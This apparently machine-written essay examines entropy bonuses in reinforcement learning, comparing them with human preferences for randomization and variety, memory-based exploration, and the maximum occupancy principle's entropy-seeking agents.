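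The students were inconsistent in 19% of cases and asked for a mixture in 25%. Both were more common when the gambles were close in value, and students who were inconsistent more often also tended to ask for mixtures more often. But only 144 of the 945 requested mixtures, or 15%, matched the student's earlier choices.

An exact match is a demanding test because the students didn't know how often each question would come up. Someone who mentally tossed a fair coin each time would have only a 37.5% chance of choosing each gamble exactly twice. The table compares the students' choices with those of someone randomizing independently at the requested odds.

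| Requested chance of the gamble with the higher expected value | Cases | Exact match | Exact match if randomizing | Same answer all four times | Same answer if randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 136 | 17% | 42% | 44% | 32% |
| 50% | 337 | 13% | 37.5% | 54% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 472 | 16% | 42% | 72% | 32% |

Even on this more lenient test, the students' earlier choices don't look like attempts to produce the mixtures they later requested. More than half of those who asked for an even split had given the same answer all four times.

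The result concerns the ordinary inconsistency of people who don't know that a question will be repeated. It doesn't refute the finding that people vary their answers when the repetition is obvious. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that finding as convincing evidence of a preference for randomization, though they suggest that students may have taken the warning as a hint that varied answers were expected.

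Their other experiments tested how much people want a coin flip. When 225 online participants could flip a coin for free, they did so in 4.7% of choices. Halving all the prizes, which brought the gambles closer together in value, raised this to 5.5%. In another group of 221, people flipped the coin 11.9% of the time when it was free, 5.9% when it cost 10 pence and 3.8% when it cost 50 pence. Three-quarters of them never paid for a flip. Those in this group who flipped more often were not noticeably more inconsistent in their other choices.

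How often people choose at random seems to depend a great deal on how researchers offer the option. Agranov and Ortoleva's 2022 survey covers one study in which 95% of people mixed at least once when they could choose from many mixtures. In another, people used an option labeled "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10% of the time, although it also gave them a random draw.

Choices on one pair of gambles are hard to explain by either simple noise or a taste for randomness. The options are 98 tokens for certain and 103 tokens for certain. The difference in expected value is 5 tokens, about the same as the 5.5 between the hard gambles described earlier. When the questions came in a row, 45% of the students in the original experiment switched on the hard pair, but nobody switched on this one. An agent that maximized expected tokens plus entropy would mix almost equally on both pairs.

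Noise can explain this if it affects people's attitudes to risk rather than the value of each option separately, since 103 tokens are better than 98 however cautious someone is. Deliberate hedging can also explain it, because mixing in a worse payment offers no protection. A bonus for unpredictability can't explain it, since an even split earns the same bonus whatever the options are.

### Probability matching is a different rule

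People sometimes confuse softmax choice with probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it turns out to be right. Suppose a light is green 70% of the time and red otherwise, in no predictable order, and a player earns $1 for each correct guess. A player who uses probability matching will guess green 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A player who always guesses green will be right 70% of the time.

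A softmax player compares expected rewards, here $0.70 and $0.30. This player guesses green 98% of the time at α = 0.1 and 60% of the time at α = 1. At α = 0.47, the softmax player guesses green 70% of the time, just as the player who matches does, but this is a coincidence. If the prize rises to $10 and α stays at 0.47, the softmax player guesses green 99.98% of the time, while the player who matches still guesses it 70% of the time.

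The confusion partly comes from a rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which choice probabilities are proportional to the "values" of the options. That rule is equivalent to a softmax only if each value is exp(u/α), where u is the option's utility, and not if the values are plain rewards or chances of being right. A softmax reproduces probability matching when each option's utility is the logarithm of its chance of being right and α is 1, but money prizes don't normally produce such utilities.

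Matching is also poor evidence of a wish to hedge, because the player can win the same prize either way and a 58% chance of winning it is worse than a 70% chance. Agranov and Ortoleva's survey describes an experiment in which people answered the same question 20 times and only one answer counted. When they instead answered one at a time and learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted, they mixed much less on matching tasks but about as much on other gambles. This suggests that some matching is a mistake people stop making when they consider each guess separately, while other mixing is more deliberate.

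### Hedging without enjoying variety

The experiments are good evidence that some people want to randomize when neither option is clearly better and the chance to mix is obvious. They are much weaker evidence that this wish explains everyday inconsistency, and little evidence that people enjoy variety. In the original experiment, a student who alternated between two gambles still received the result of only one.

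Someone who hedges wants particular odds over the outcomes and doesn't care how those odds are produced. Suppose a shop sells curry, soup and a sealed box that is equally likely to contain either. A person who wants an even chance of each can buy the box every day, and gains nothing by choosing among the three at random. An agent that values curry and soup equally and is also rewarded for entropy would split its choices evenly among all three, because the box is a separate action. Adding the box raises the agent's entropy bonus from 0.69α to 1.10α, although it offers no new meal.

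Agranov and Ortoleva also mention early results in which the same people who liked randomizing over gains disliked it over losses. With a fixed entropy term, turning gains into losses by subtracting the same amount from every payoff would leave the mixture unchanged. If the early results hold up, these people were responding to what they might win or lose, and whether they liked randomizing depended on whether it seemed to help.

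## Random policies compared with variety in what happens

When people say they like variety, they usually mean that they want the things they eat, read or do to differ from one another. An entropy term rewards an agent for being unpredictable, but an unpredictable agent can still do the same thing several times in a row.

### Three dishes over three nights

Suppose a program chooses a household's dinner each night from curry, soup and salad, and the household likes all three equally. Choosing at random with equal probabilities gives the highest possible entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10, per night. But this policy repeats the previous night's dish one time in three. Only 6 of the 27 equally likely menus for three nights (22%) include all three dishes. On average, it takes 5.5 nights for the household to eat each dish at least once.

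A fixed rotation of curry, soup and salad has zero entropy every night, because last night's dish determines tonight's. Yet any three nights in a row include all three dishes. Since the dishes have equal rewards, an entropy term of any strength α ranks the random policy above the rotation, by 1.10α per night.

The table adds a third policy, which picks one dish at random on the first night and serves it again on the other two.

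| Policy | Total entropy of the three choices | Entropy of the average menu over many runs | Average entropy of the menu within one run | Average number of different dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random every night | 3.30 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 2.11 |
| One random draw, then repeat | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed rotation | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3 |

Averaged over many runs, all three policies serve each dish equally often. But with the single draw, the dish varies only between runs, so a household that goes through one run eats the same dinner three times.

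If a household chooses only one dinner, a random choice among three dishes still has an entropy of 1.10, but the household eats only one of them. Random choices can produce variety across a group if they are independent. If 300 households each choose once this way, about 100 will eat each dish. If all 300 households' programs use the same random number, each policy still has an entropy of 1.10, but everyone eats the same dish. A planner could assign each dish to exactly 100 households without any randomness.

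### Rewarding a varied history

A designer who wants varied dinners can reward the menu as a whole. Suppose the household rates curry 8, soup 7 and salad 5, and the program also gets a bonus b for each different dish it serves over three nights.

| Menu | Score | b = 0.5 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry three times | 24 + b | 24.5 | 26 | 28 |
| Curry twice, soup once | 23 + 2b | 24 | 27 | 31 |
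| One of each | 20 + 3b | 21.5 | 26 | 32 |

The program should add soup once b exceeds 1, and salad once b exceeds 3. Here b measures how much the household values variety in the ordinary sense, as the number of rating points it would give up for another kind of dinner.

As with single dishes, randomizing can't beat always choosing the best menu, even when chance affects what happens, for instance when the shop sometimes runs out of soup. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) treat the agent's whole history as its current situation and give the whole reward at the end. This turns the task into an ordinary decision problem, which always has a deterministic solution. The agent's history then fully determines its choices.

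The drawback is that the number of histories grows exponentially. Three dishes over 30 nights allow more than 200 trillion menus. But the agent often needs only a summary of the history. For the bonus above, the dishes it has already served and the number of nights remaining are enough.

An even simpler method is to include last night's dish in the situation and give the program a point whenever tonight's dish is different. But the program could then alternate between curry and soup forever and never serve salad, so the designer has to decide how far back the comparison should go.

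### Covering every place in a single run

The same issue arises when researchers train robots to explore. A common approach is to maximize state entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over different places, whereas the entropy term in earlier sections concerns the agent's choice of action. State entropy is closer to variety in what happens, but researchers usually calculate it from the average over many runs.

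Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, object that an agent may have only one run to explore. They describe an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough steps to visit every spot in both. A memoryless agent picks a room with equal probability, tours it, returns to the middle and picks again the same way. Over many runs it spends equal time in each room, so the entropy of its average state distribution is as high as possible. But in half of those runs, on average, it picks the same room twice and never sees the other. An agent that remembers where it has been goes to the other room next, so it sees both in every run.

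Mutti and colleagues calculate the entropy of the places visited within each run and then average it over runs. They prove that some deterministic policy with memory always achieves the best possible score on this measure. A memoryless policy falls short of that score wherever it has to randomize, which it does to make up for not knowing where it has been.

They tested this on two small problems. The first is a simplified version of the two rooms, with a middle state, one state on each side and nine steps. From the middle, the policy with memory went to the side it had not just come from, and it always followed an ideal path. The best memoryless policy chose a side at random and often returned to the one it had just left. The second problem is a river whose far end is hard for the agent to reach. Both policies were equally good at getting there, but only the one with memory then evened out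 its visits to the other places.

The memoryless policies in these tests use the same rule at every step. A policy with access to a clock may do better, since it can follow a calendar such as "curry on Monday, soup on Tuesday" and produce variety without any record of past meals. But a calendar can't adjust to random events. Suppose a supplier delivers curry or soup on the first night, with equal probability, and the program chooses between them on the second. A program that remembers the delivery can always serve the other dish, while a calendar repeats the first night's dish half the time, whatever it lists for the second night.

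The companion paper by Mutti and colleagues explains that this problem doesn't arise with ordinary rewards because a return is a sum, so averaging it over runs gives the same result as calculating it from the average run. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy within runs is often lower than the entropy of the average run and can't exceed it. For the random policy in the dinner table, the first figure is 0.67 and the second is 1.10. The paper finds similar gaps for objectives that penalize risk and for those that reward imitating an expert. It also proves an upper limit on the loss from optimizing the wrong version, and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the objective pools n runs. The gap therefore matters most for an agent that gets one attempt, such as a program trading with real money.

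However, Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. They suggest approximations, such as remembering only the last few places. Remembering the last two is enough in the simplified version of the rooms. If even that takes too much computation, a designer may reasonably use randomness as an easier way to get some variety.

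### What an entropy term can and cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an agent's objective by which rankings of policies each can produce. One of them, regularized reinforcement learning, adds to the reward a function of the agent's action probabilities in each situation, such as entropy.

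Regularized learning can produce a ranking that no reward on whole histories can. If two paths are equally good under a reward on histories, any random mixture of them is worth the same as either one. Subramani and colleagues show that under an entropy penalty, the mixture ranks below both paths. By the same argument with the sign reversed, it ranks above both under an entropy bonus. This violates the independence axiom, as described in the previous section.

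A more relevant limitation is that regularized learning can't always rank alternating between two actions above repeating either one, as Subramani and colleagues prove. To adapt their example, suppose a program serves curry or soup at lunch and again at dinner. A household that wants variety would prefer one of each, in either order, to the same dish twice.

An ordinary reward gives each meal its own score and adds them up. Together, the two varied days contain one curry lunch, one soup lunch, one curry dinner and one soup dinner, and so do the two repetitive days. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so the varied days can't both score higher than the repetitive ones.

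An entropy term doesn't help, because all four plans are deterministic and deterministic plans earn no entropy bonus. The proof also covers every other function of the action probabilities, since those functions score each situation separately too. The agent may still rank tossing a coin at each meal above all four plans, even though the coin produces a repetitive day half the time.

Other ways of stating objectives can express the household's wish. A reward machine keeps a simple record of what has happened and bases each reward on it, so it can reward soup only after curry. A formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, can require that curry always follow soup and soup always follow curry. Subramani and colleagues compare only policies that depend on the current situation alone, but they note that similar limits hold when policies have memory.

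### Copies of an action

The entropy bonus also depends on how the designer divides the possibilities into actions. With curry rated 8, soup rated 7 and α = 1, the softmax policy orders soup 27% of the time. If the menu lists the same soup three times, the policy treats each listing as a separate action, and soup's total share rises to 52%. Listing an action k times changes its total probability as much as raising its reward by α ln k. Here, three listings are equivalent to adding 1.10 to soup's rating, which is more than the one-point difference between the dishes.

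Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem in movement. If two of three actions lead to the same place, an agent that chooses evenly among them goes there two-thirds of the time. They instead reward the entropy of the next state. In an environment without chance, the bonus for an action is minus the logarithm of the combined probability of all the actions that lead to the same place. Duplicate actions no longer add to the reward, and the agent goes to each of the two places half the time. They demonstrated the method in a grid of four rooms where the goal was up and to the left but the agent had many duplicate actions for moving right.

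When outcomes are random, the entropy of the next state comes partly from the agent's choice and partly from the environment. For example, always buying the previous section's sealed box, which holds either curry or soup, gives the next dinner an entropy of 0.69, the same as tossing a coin to choose between the two dishes. Baram and colleagues remove the environment's share because it is undesirable when the aim is control. Under the remaining term, tossing the coin still earns a bonus of 0.69 and buying the box earns none, although the dinners are equally varied. This bonus therefore rewards the agent's influence over the outcome more than variety in it.

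Both versions give the highest score to a policy that makes curry, soup and salad equally likely tonight, regardless of what the household ate on previous nights.

### Changing the units

When actions are continuous quantities, entropy also depends on how the designer measures them. If a cooking program picks an amount of salt uniformly at random between 0 and 10 grams, its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. If the designer measures the salt in milligrams instead, the same policy has an entropy of ln 10,000, or 9.21.

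Changing the unit from grams to milligrams adds the same constant to every policy's score, so it makes no difference in a single decision but can cause reward inflation when the program controls how long a run lasts. Suppose all amounts of salt are equally good, each adjustment reduces the reward by 0.5, and the program can stop at any time. With α = 0.1, the entropy bonus per adjustment is 0.23 in grams and 0.92 in milligrams. The program therefore stops at once if it works in grams, but keeps adjusting the salt for as long as it can if it works in milligrams.

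Even for a single decision, the entropy term can favor different probabilities depending on how the same options are measured. Suppose a program chooses the size of a pizza between 20 and 40 centimetres across, and every size is equally good. If the program chooses a diameter, the entropy term favors an even spread over diameters, so half the pizzas are less than 30 centimetres across. If it chooses an area, the term favors an even spread over areas, so only 42% of the pizzas are that small.

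A KL penalty can avoid these problems. A change of units affects the policy and the reference policy equally, so it cancels out. Adding copies of soup also changes nothing if the designer divides soup's reference probability among them. But the designer must still judge which differences are important when choosing the reference policy.

### Boredom and novelty

Many people want variety to include novelty, but even the fixed rotation offers nothing new after the third night. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), by the artificial intelligence writer Yudkowsky, argues that people value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. It lists boredom alongside sympathy and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove most of the value from the future.

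In Yudkowsky's essay, an experience is novel if it contains something to learn that earlier insights don't already cover. Playing one level of a video game forever is boring, even if the pixels change color slightly each time. But nobody should want to get bored of breathing, or of changing their beliefs when they see new evidence. He suggests looking for novelty in activities that are neither as basic as breathing nor as general as thinking.

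Boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore. Yudkowsky argues that people now want novelty whether or not exploring is useful, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception. For contrast, he imagines an efficient explorer, a machine that cares only about making paperclips. It would devote many resources to finding better methods at first, do less research as the improvements got smaller, and spend most of its existence repeating the best method it had found.

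In the lunch program, exploration loses its value as fewer lunches remain. Suppose curry is the best dish so far, and an untried dish has a 10% chance of being one point better and a 90% chance of being two points worse. Trying it lowers today's expected rating by 1.7 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) but raises the expected rating of every later lunch by 0.1 points, because the program will switch if the new dish is better. The experiment is therefore worthwhile only if more than 17 lunches remain afterwards. On the last day, an efficient explorer orders curry, though a person who enjoys new food for its own sake might still try the other dish.

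### Replies to the argument

One commenter on the essay replied that boredom is useful to any searcher. An efficient search of a large, mostly unexplored space avoids returning to the same region, and boredom makes people behave the same way. According to the commenter, the paperclip machine stops exploring only because it has nothing worthwhile left to find.

Yudkowsky later answered that a form of boredom would be useful to any ideal decision-maker, but that it leads to a future people would consider boring and worthless. The commenter objected that Yudkowsky had asserted this with little argument.

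The reply is right that exploration need not end soon. If restaurants keep changing their recipes, the lunch program should keep trying new dishes, and a subject such as mathematics may never run out of discoveries. But the paperclip machine would explore only where it expected to find ways to make more paperclips, and only while the expected improvement justified the resources used. It might ignore almost all of mathematics, even if there were always more to discover. Yudkowsky's distinction between the two kinds of boredom therefore holds even if useful searching never ends, though it doesn't show how dull the resulting future would be.

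Another commenter doubted that people care as much about learning as the essay suggests. The commenter said many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and may want a new car or a promotion for the status. Someone replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't eat the same food or watch the same film every time. Others pointed out that some players enjoy thousands of rounds of the same racing game, and that strawberries become appealing again after six months.

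The strawberry example suggests that people may value at least two things, novelty and change. Novelty requires something they haven't learned yet, but a change can be welcome even when it brings back something familiar. A rotation of three familiar dishes provides change without novelty, so an account based only on learning would not explain what a household likes about it.

### How the entropy term compares

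Unlike efficient exploration, an entropy term with a fixed strength doesn't fade as the agent learns, and in this respect it is more like a value for variety. On the last day, when trying something new can't improve any later choice, the agent still mixes its actions as it did before.

But the entropy term doesn't reward avoiding recent repeats or trying new things, which people seem to want. It depends only on the probabilities of tonight's choices, so curry gets the same bonus whether the household last ate it yesterday or a year ago. A dish nobody has tasted gets no more than an equally likely familiar one. Because the term counts copies of an action separately, Yudkowsky's video game with slightly different pixels would count as another option.

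The entropy term also applies at whatever level the designer defines the actions, so a language model can earn the bonus by rewording the same solution.

Increasing α doesn't correct this. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who get bored much faster than people do, and suggests that their civilization would look needlessly chaotic to us because they would never play one game long enough to become good at it. An agent with a large α may similarly abandon a rewarding activity while it still has plenty to learn from it, then return at random to one it has already exhausted.

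## Agents whose goal is entropy itself

Most researchers who use an entropy term also give the agent a task. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) keep only the entropy. They propose the maximum occupancy principle, which holds that the goal of behavior is to have as wide a range of future paths as possible, where a path is a sequence of actions and the states they lead to. On this view, animals eat so that they can keep moving, and survival matters only because a dead animal has no future paths.

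### The objective and the argument for it

The agent maximizes

V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( α H(action | sₜ) + β H(next state | sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The first entropy is the familiar one, the randomness of the agent's choices. The second, weighted by β, measures how unpredictable the result of a chosen action is. In a world without chance, the second entropy is always zero, so β makes no difference.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues justify using entropy by setting conditions on how much an agent should gain from a path of probability p. The gain must depend only on p, change smoothly with it, and be larger for rarer paths. The average gain from a two-step path must also equal the sum of the average gains from its steps. The logarithm meets this last condition because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns products into sums. If an agent makes two fair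 coin-flip choices in a row, each complete path has probability 1/4 and a gain of ln 4, which is twice the gain of ln 2 from each step. A simpler measure such as 1 − p fails because it gives 0.75 for the whole path but 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the steps. The researchers prove that only −ln p, times a positive constant, meets all the conditions, and the average of −ln p is entropy.

The proof is sound, but it rests largely on its first condition, that the gain depends only on probability. Under this condition, a walk through a museum and a walk around a car park count the same whenever they are equally likely. The theorem therefore singles out entropy from measures that already ignore what the paths contain. It also applies to the joint probability of an action and its result, which gives the two entropies equal weight. Weighting them separately is a further choice, and most of the simulations set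 β to zero.

### From the objective to a policy

The solution follows the same steps as the soft Bellman equations, with no reward in them. Each action brings β times the entropy of its result, plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. That total takes the place of the reward in the softmax formula:

π(a | s) = exp( [β H(next state | s, a) + γ E V(s′)] / α ) / Z(s)

V(s) = α ln Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. As before, applying the equations repeatedly leads to the one solution. If the agent always has two safe moves, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the value of its situation rises from a starting guess of zero to 0.69, then 1.32, and eventually settles at 6.93.

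The weight α no longer determines how much reward the agent gives up for entropy, because there is no reward. Doubling both α and β doubles every value and leaves the policy unchanged, so only their ratio matters.

### Why the agent avoids death

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where its only action is "stay". Entropy there is always zero, so the state's value is zero too. Suppose an agent at a cliff edge can either step off or move to open ground, where it will always have two safe moves. Open ground is worth ln 2/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 the agent chooses it with odds of 512 to 1, without any explicit reward for being alive.

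If an agent has one unit of energy left and only one of its two moves leads to food, it faces the same decision as at the cliff. When its reserves are full, it loses little by wandering, so it chooses more evenly between its moves.

This result depends on how the designer describes death. If a dead agent could still issue either of two commands, even though neither did anything, the formula would assign death the same value as open ground. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, argues that the apparent goal-directedness of these agents relies on a survival constraint hidden in how the modeler divides the system into actions and states.

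Replacing entropy with a KL penalty for deviating from a uniform distribution over actions also removes the agent's incentive to avoid death, because the penalty does not reward having more actions available. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the resulting agent walks at random, whatever dangers are nearby.

| Agent at the cliff | Chance of stepping off, γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
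| Entropy, one action when dead | 33% | 0.2% | less than 1 in 10^29 |
| Entropy, two useless actions when dead | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| KL penalty toward an even split | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first row also shows that an agent with little concern for the future takes large risks, because it gives little weight to the choices it would lose.

### What the agents did

In the first simulation, the entropy agent lived in a grid of four rooms with a food source in a corner of each. It had nine moves, including standing still, and lost one unit of energy at every step. Food restored 10 units, up to a maximum of 100. The researchers compared the entropy agent with a random walker and with an agent that maximized reward from food. To make the reward agent less predictable, they had it take a random action with a fixed probability, chosen so that it lived as long on average as the entropy agent.

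Over 50,000 steps, the entropy agent visited all four rooms. When its energy was low, it headed to food with almost no randomness. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker starved before exploring much of the arena.

Another simulation put a mouse in a grid with a cat, a home that the cat could not enter, and one food source. The mouse maximized the entropy of its actions. It often lured the cat around an obstacle and then reached the unguarded food, going clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. A mouse that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive did this too, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise.

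The third agent was a cart with a pole hinged to it. The run ended if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. The reward agent kept the pole nearly upright, while the entropy agent swung it from side to side, which the researchers call dancing. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with all rewards set to zero. It learned to walk, spin and jump, while a robot rewarded for staying alive spent long periods without going anywhere. When they added hunger and a food source, the entropy-trained robot went straight to the food and then wandered off.

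### A survival reward under another name

The comparison is not entirely fair to the reward agents, because they act randomly with the same probability at the edge of danger as in the middle of a safe room. Matching their lifetimes to the entropy agent's therefore limits how random they can be anywhere, whereas the entropy agent can act more randomly where it is safe.

For the cart, the objective can also be written as a reward for staying alive minus a KL penalty, because entropy equals ln n minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the n available actions. The cart has five actions while the run lasts and one afterwards, so the entropy agent receives ln 5, or 1.61, for each step alive, minus a penalty for choosing unevenly. Dividing everything by 1.61 gives a reward of 1 per step alive and a KL penalty of strength 0.62.

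The researchers define an extrinsic reward as any signal that depends on neither the policy nor the transition probabilities. The ln n part meets that definition, so the dancing cart and the upright cart both have a survival reward. They differ in how they randomize.

This also weakens an argument in a later review by members of the same group. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) say that giving death an infinitely negative reward would not reproduce the behavior, because the agent would stay as far from danger as possible. That may be true, but a modest reward for living, combined with a KL penalty, reproduces the behavior exactly.

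### How much comes from the body and the world

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that in open space with no dangers, the best policy under the principle is a random walk. The agent's circling of the obstacle depends on the presence of a cat, and its dance depends on a pole that swings. Without energy or death, the agent would have no reason to pursue food or escape. The researchers agree that such features are critical for interesting behavior.

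The behavior also depends on the objective, since the random walker starved in the same four rooms. The objective makes the agent prefer to stay where it still has choices and act randomly wherever that is safe. The agent's body and surroundings determine what this looks like.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) provides a better comparison than constant random noise. Its agents live on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. The rival method is active inference, in which an agent tries to avoid states it expects not to be in and to reduce ambiguity in what it observes. The active inference agent's choices also become less random as its energy falls. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote adjusted that agent's overall randomness until the two agents had similar policy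 entropy and lifespans.

The entropy agent still traveled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for active inference. Two agents can therefore be equally unpredictable from step to step and still travel between places at very different rates. In this world, the food sources are the only places with clear observations, which draws the active inference agent to them, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect it to explore more broadly where uncertainty is spread across many things.

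### Noise, roulette and a pet

The strongest test of entropy as a goal is how the agent treats movement that serves no purpose. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighboring spot whatever action it chose. A larger β drew the agent into the room, while a larger γ kept it away. It stayed away because it could not reliably reach food from there, which threatened its future choices, and not because the noise was pointless.

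A casino with free meals would remove that threat. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call this the paradox of the "grand roulette", in which a gambler with a vast number of possible bets plays forever. A wheel with 1,000 bets offers up to 6.9 units of action entropy per spin, compared with 2.2 for the nine moves in the grid. They present the paradox as a caricature that shows how theories of motivation differ, but the gambler is following the objective correctly. They also list paradoxes for three rival theories, including reward maximization.

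They also acknowledge that entropy favors jerky, highly random limb movements. They argue that animals don't move this way because it would damage their joints and ligaments, and that pain and fatigue may have evolved as warnings. If so, an animal whose joints couldn't be damaged would have much less reason to avoid these movements.

An agent that seeks entropy can also favor random movement over learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent with two actions. One reveals an unknown fact about how the world works, and the other leads to one of two places at random and reveals nothing. The agent chooses once, and nothing happens afterwards. With α = β = 1, the random outcome adds ln 2 to the value of the second action, which doubles its odds of being chosen. The best policy therefore chooses the informative action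 only one time in three. With β = 0 it would do so half the time, since the objective doesn't reward learning itself. This is a fair objection to treating the principle as an account of curiosity, though not to the narrower claim that agents seek varied paths.

The experiment that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism has a similar weakness. An agent can open or close a fence that confines a randomly moving pet. The fence is open about half the time when β = 0 and almost always when β = 1, because the pet's position is part of the agent's state and a free pet is harder to predict. The agent would have the same reason to open the fence for a rolling marble, but not for a pet that always went back to sleep in the same corner.

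### Counting places instead of surprises

The second entropy in the objective rewards unpredictable results, which isn't the same as visiting many places. An earlier paper from the group used state entropy instead. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, study an agent that maximizes the long-run average of

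r(s, a) − α ln π(a | s) − β ln p(s),

where p(s) is the share of time it spends in state s. The last term, which supplies the state entropy, matters even in a world without chance.

This objective is harder to optimize directly, because a change in the policy alters p(s) everywhere. Grytskyy and colleagues instead solve for the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The objective is concave in these shares, so it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, and the constraints are linear. When both weights are positive, exactly one distribution is best, and dividing it by p(s) gives the policy.

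Suppose there are four rooms in a ring, with no reward, and at each step the agent can stay or move on to the next. If the score is the entropy of the places it visits, touring the rooms in a fixed order gives the highest possible score, ln 4, or about 1.39. If the entropy of its actions is added with equal weight, tossing a coin at each step raises the score to 2.08. The agent still spends a quarter of its time in each room, but it now stays still half the time.

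### From what animals do to what is worth wanting

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose the principle as a theory of natural behavior. It predicts that animals keep varying their behavior after they have finished learning. They note that well-trained mice still make occasional random choices in simple tasks, and that adult male birds sing more variably alone than when courting. Moreno-Bote and colleagues add that rats prefer exploring mazes to staying in a cage with free food, and that monkeys give up rewards to get information they cannot use.

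These findings count against the view that animals only collect food, but they support several other motives at least as well as they support entropy seeking. The monkeys' behavior looks like curiosity, and the birds may be practicing. The mice's random choices could be lapses of attention. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which concerns fruit flies, sorts computational theories of exploration into those based on curiosity, entropy and competency, and notes that the full range of motives behind animal behavior is not yet understood.

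There is also evidence from dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. In mice exploring an open arena, spontaneous bursts of dopamine made the movements that followed more variable. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that the bursts may signal how surprising an upcoming action is. But a mouse was also more likely to repeat the movement that coincided with a burst, as it would after an ordinary reward.

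Even strong evidence that animals maximize path entropy would not show that it is worth maximizing, because evolved drives also include cravings and aggression that people have good reason to resist. A drive for varied movement could have evolved because it helped animals find food and escape predators. An animal could still seek varied movement for its own sake, just as people can value novelty that no longer helps them survive.

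The theorem about occupancy shows how to measure the range of an agent's paths under certain conditions, but it doesn't show why a wider range is better. Defending path entropy as a value requires a separate argument. The defender would also have to explain why it is wrong to refuse a lifetime at the roulette wheel. One reply is that real people would get tired or miss their friends. But if a life at the wheel is bad because of what it leaves out, then the value of a path depends on more than its improbability.
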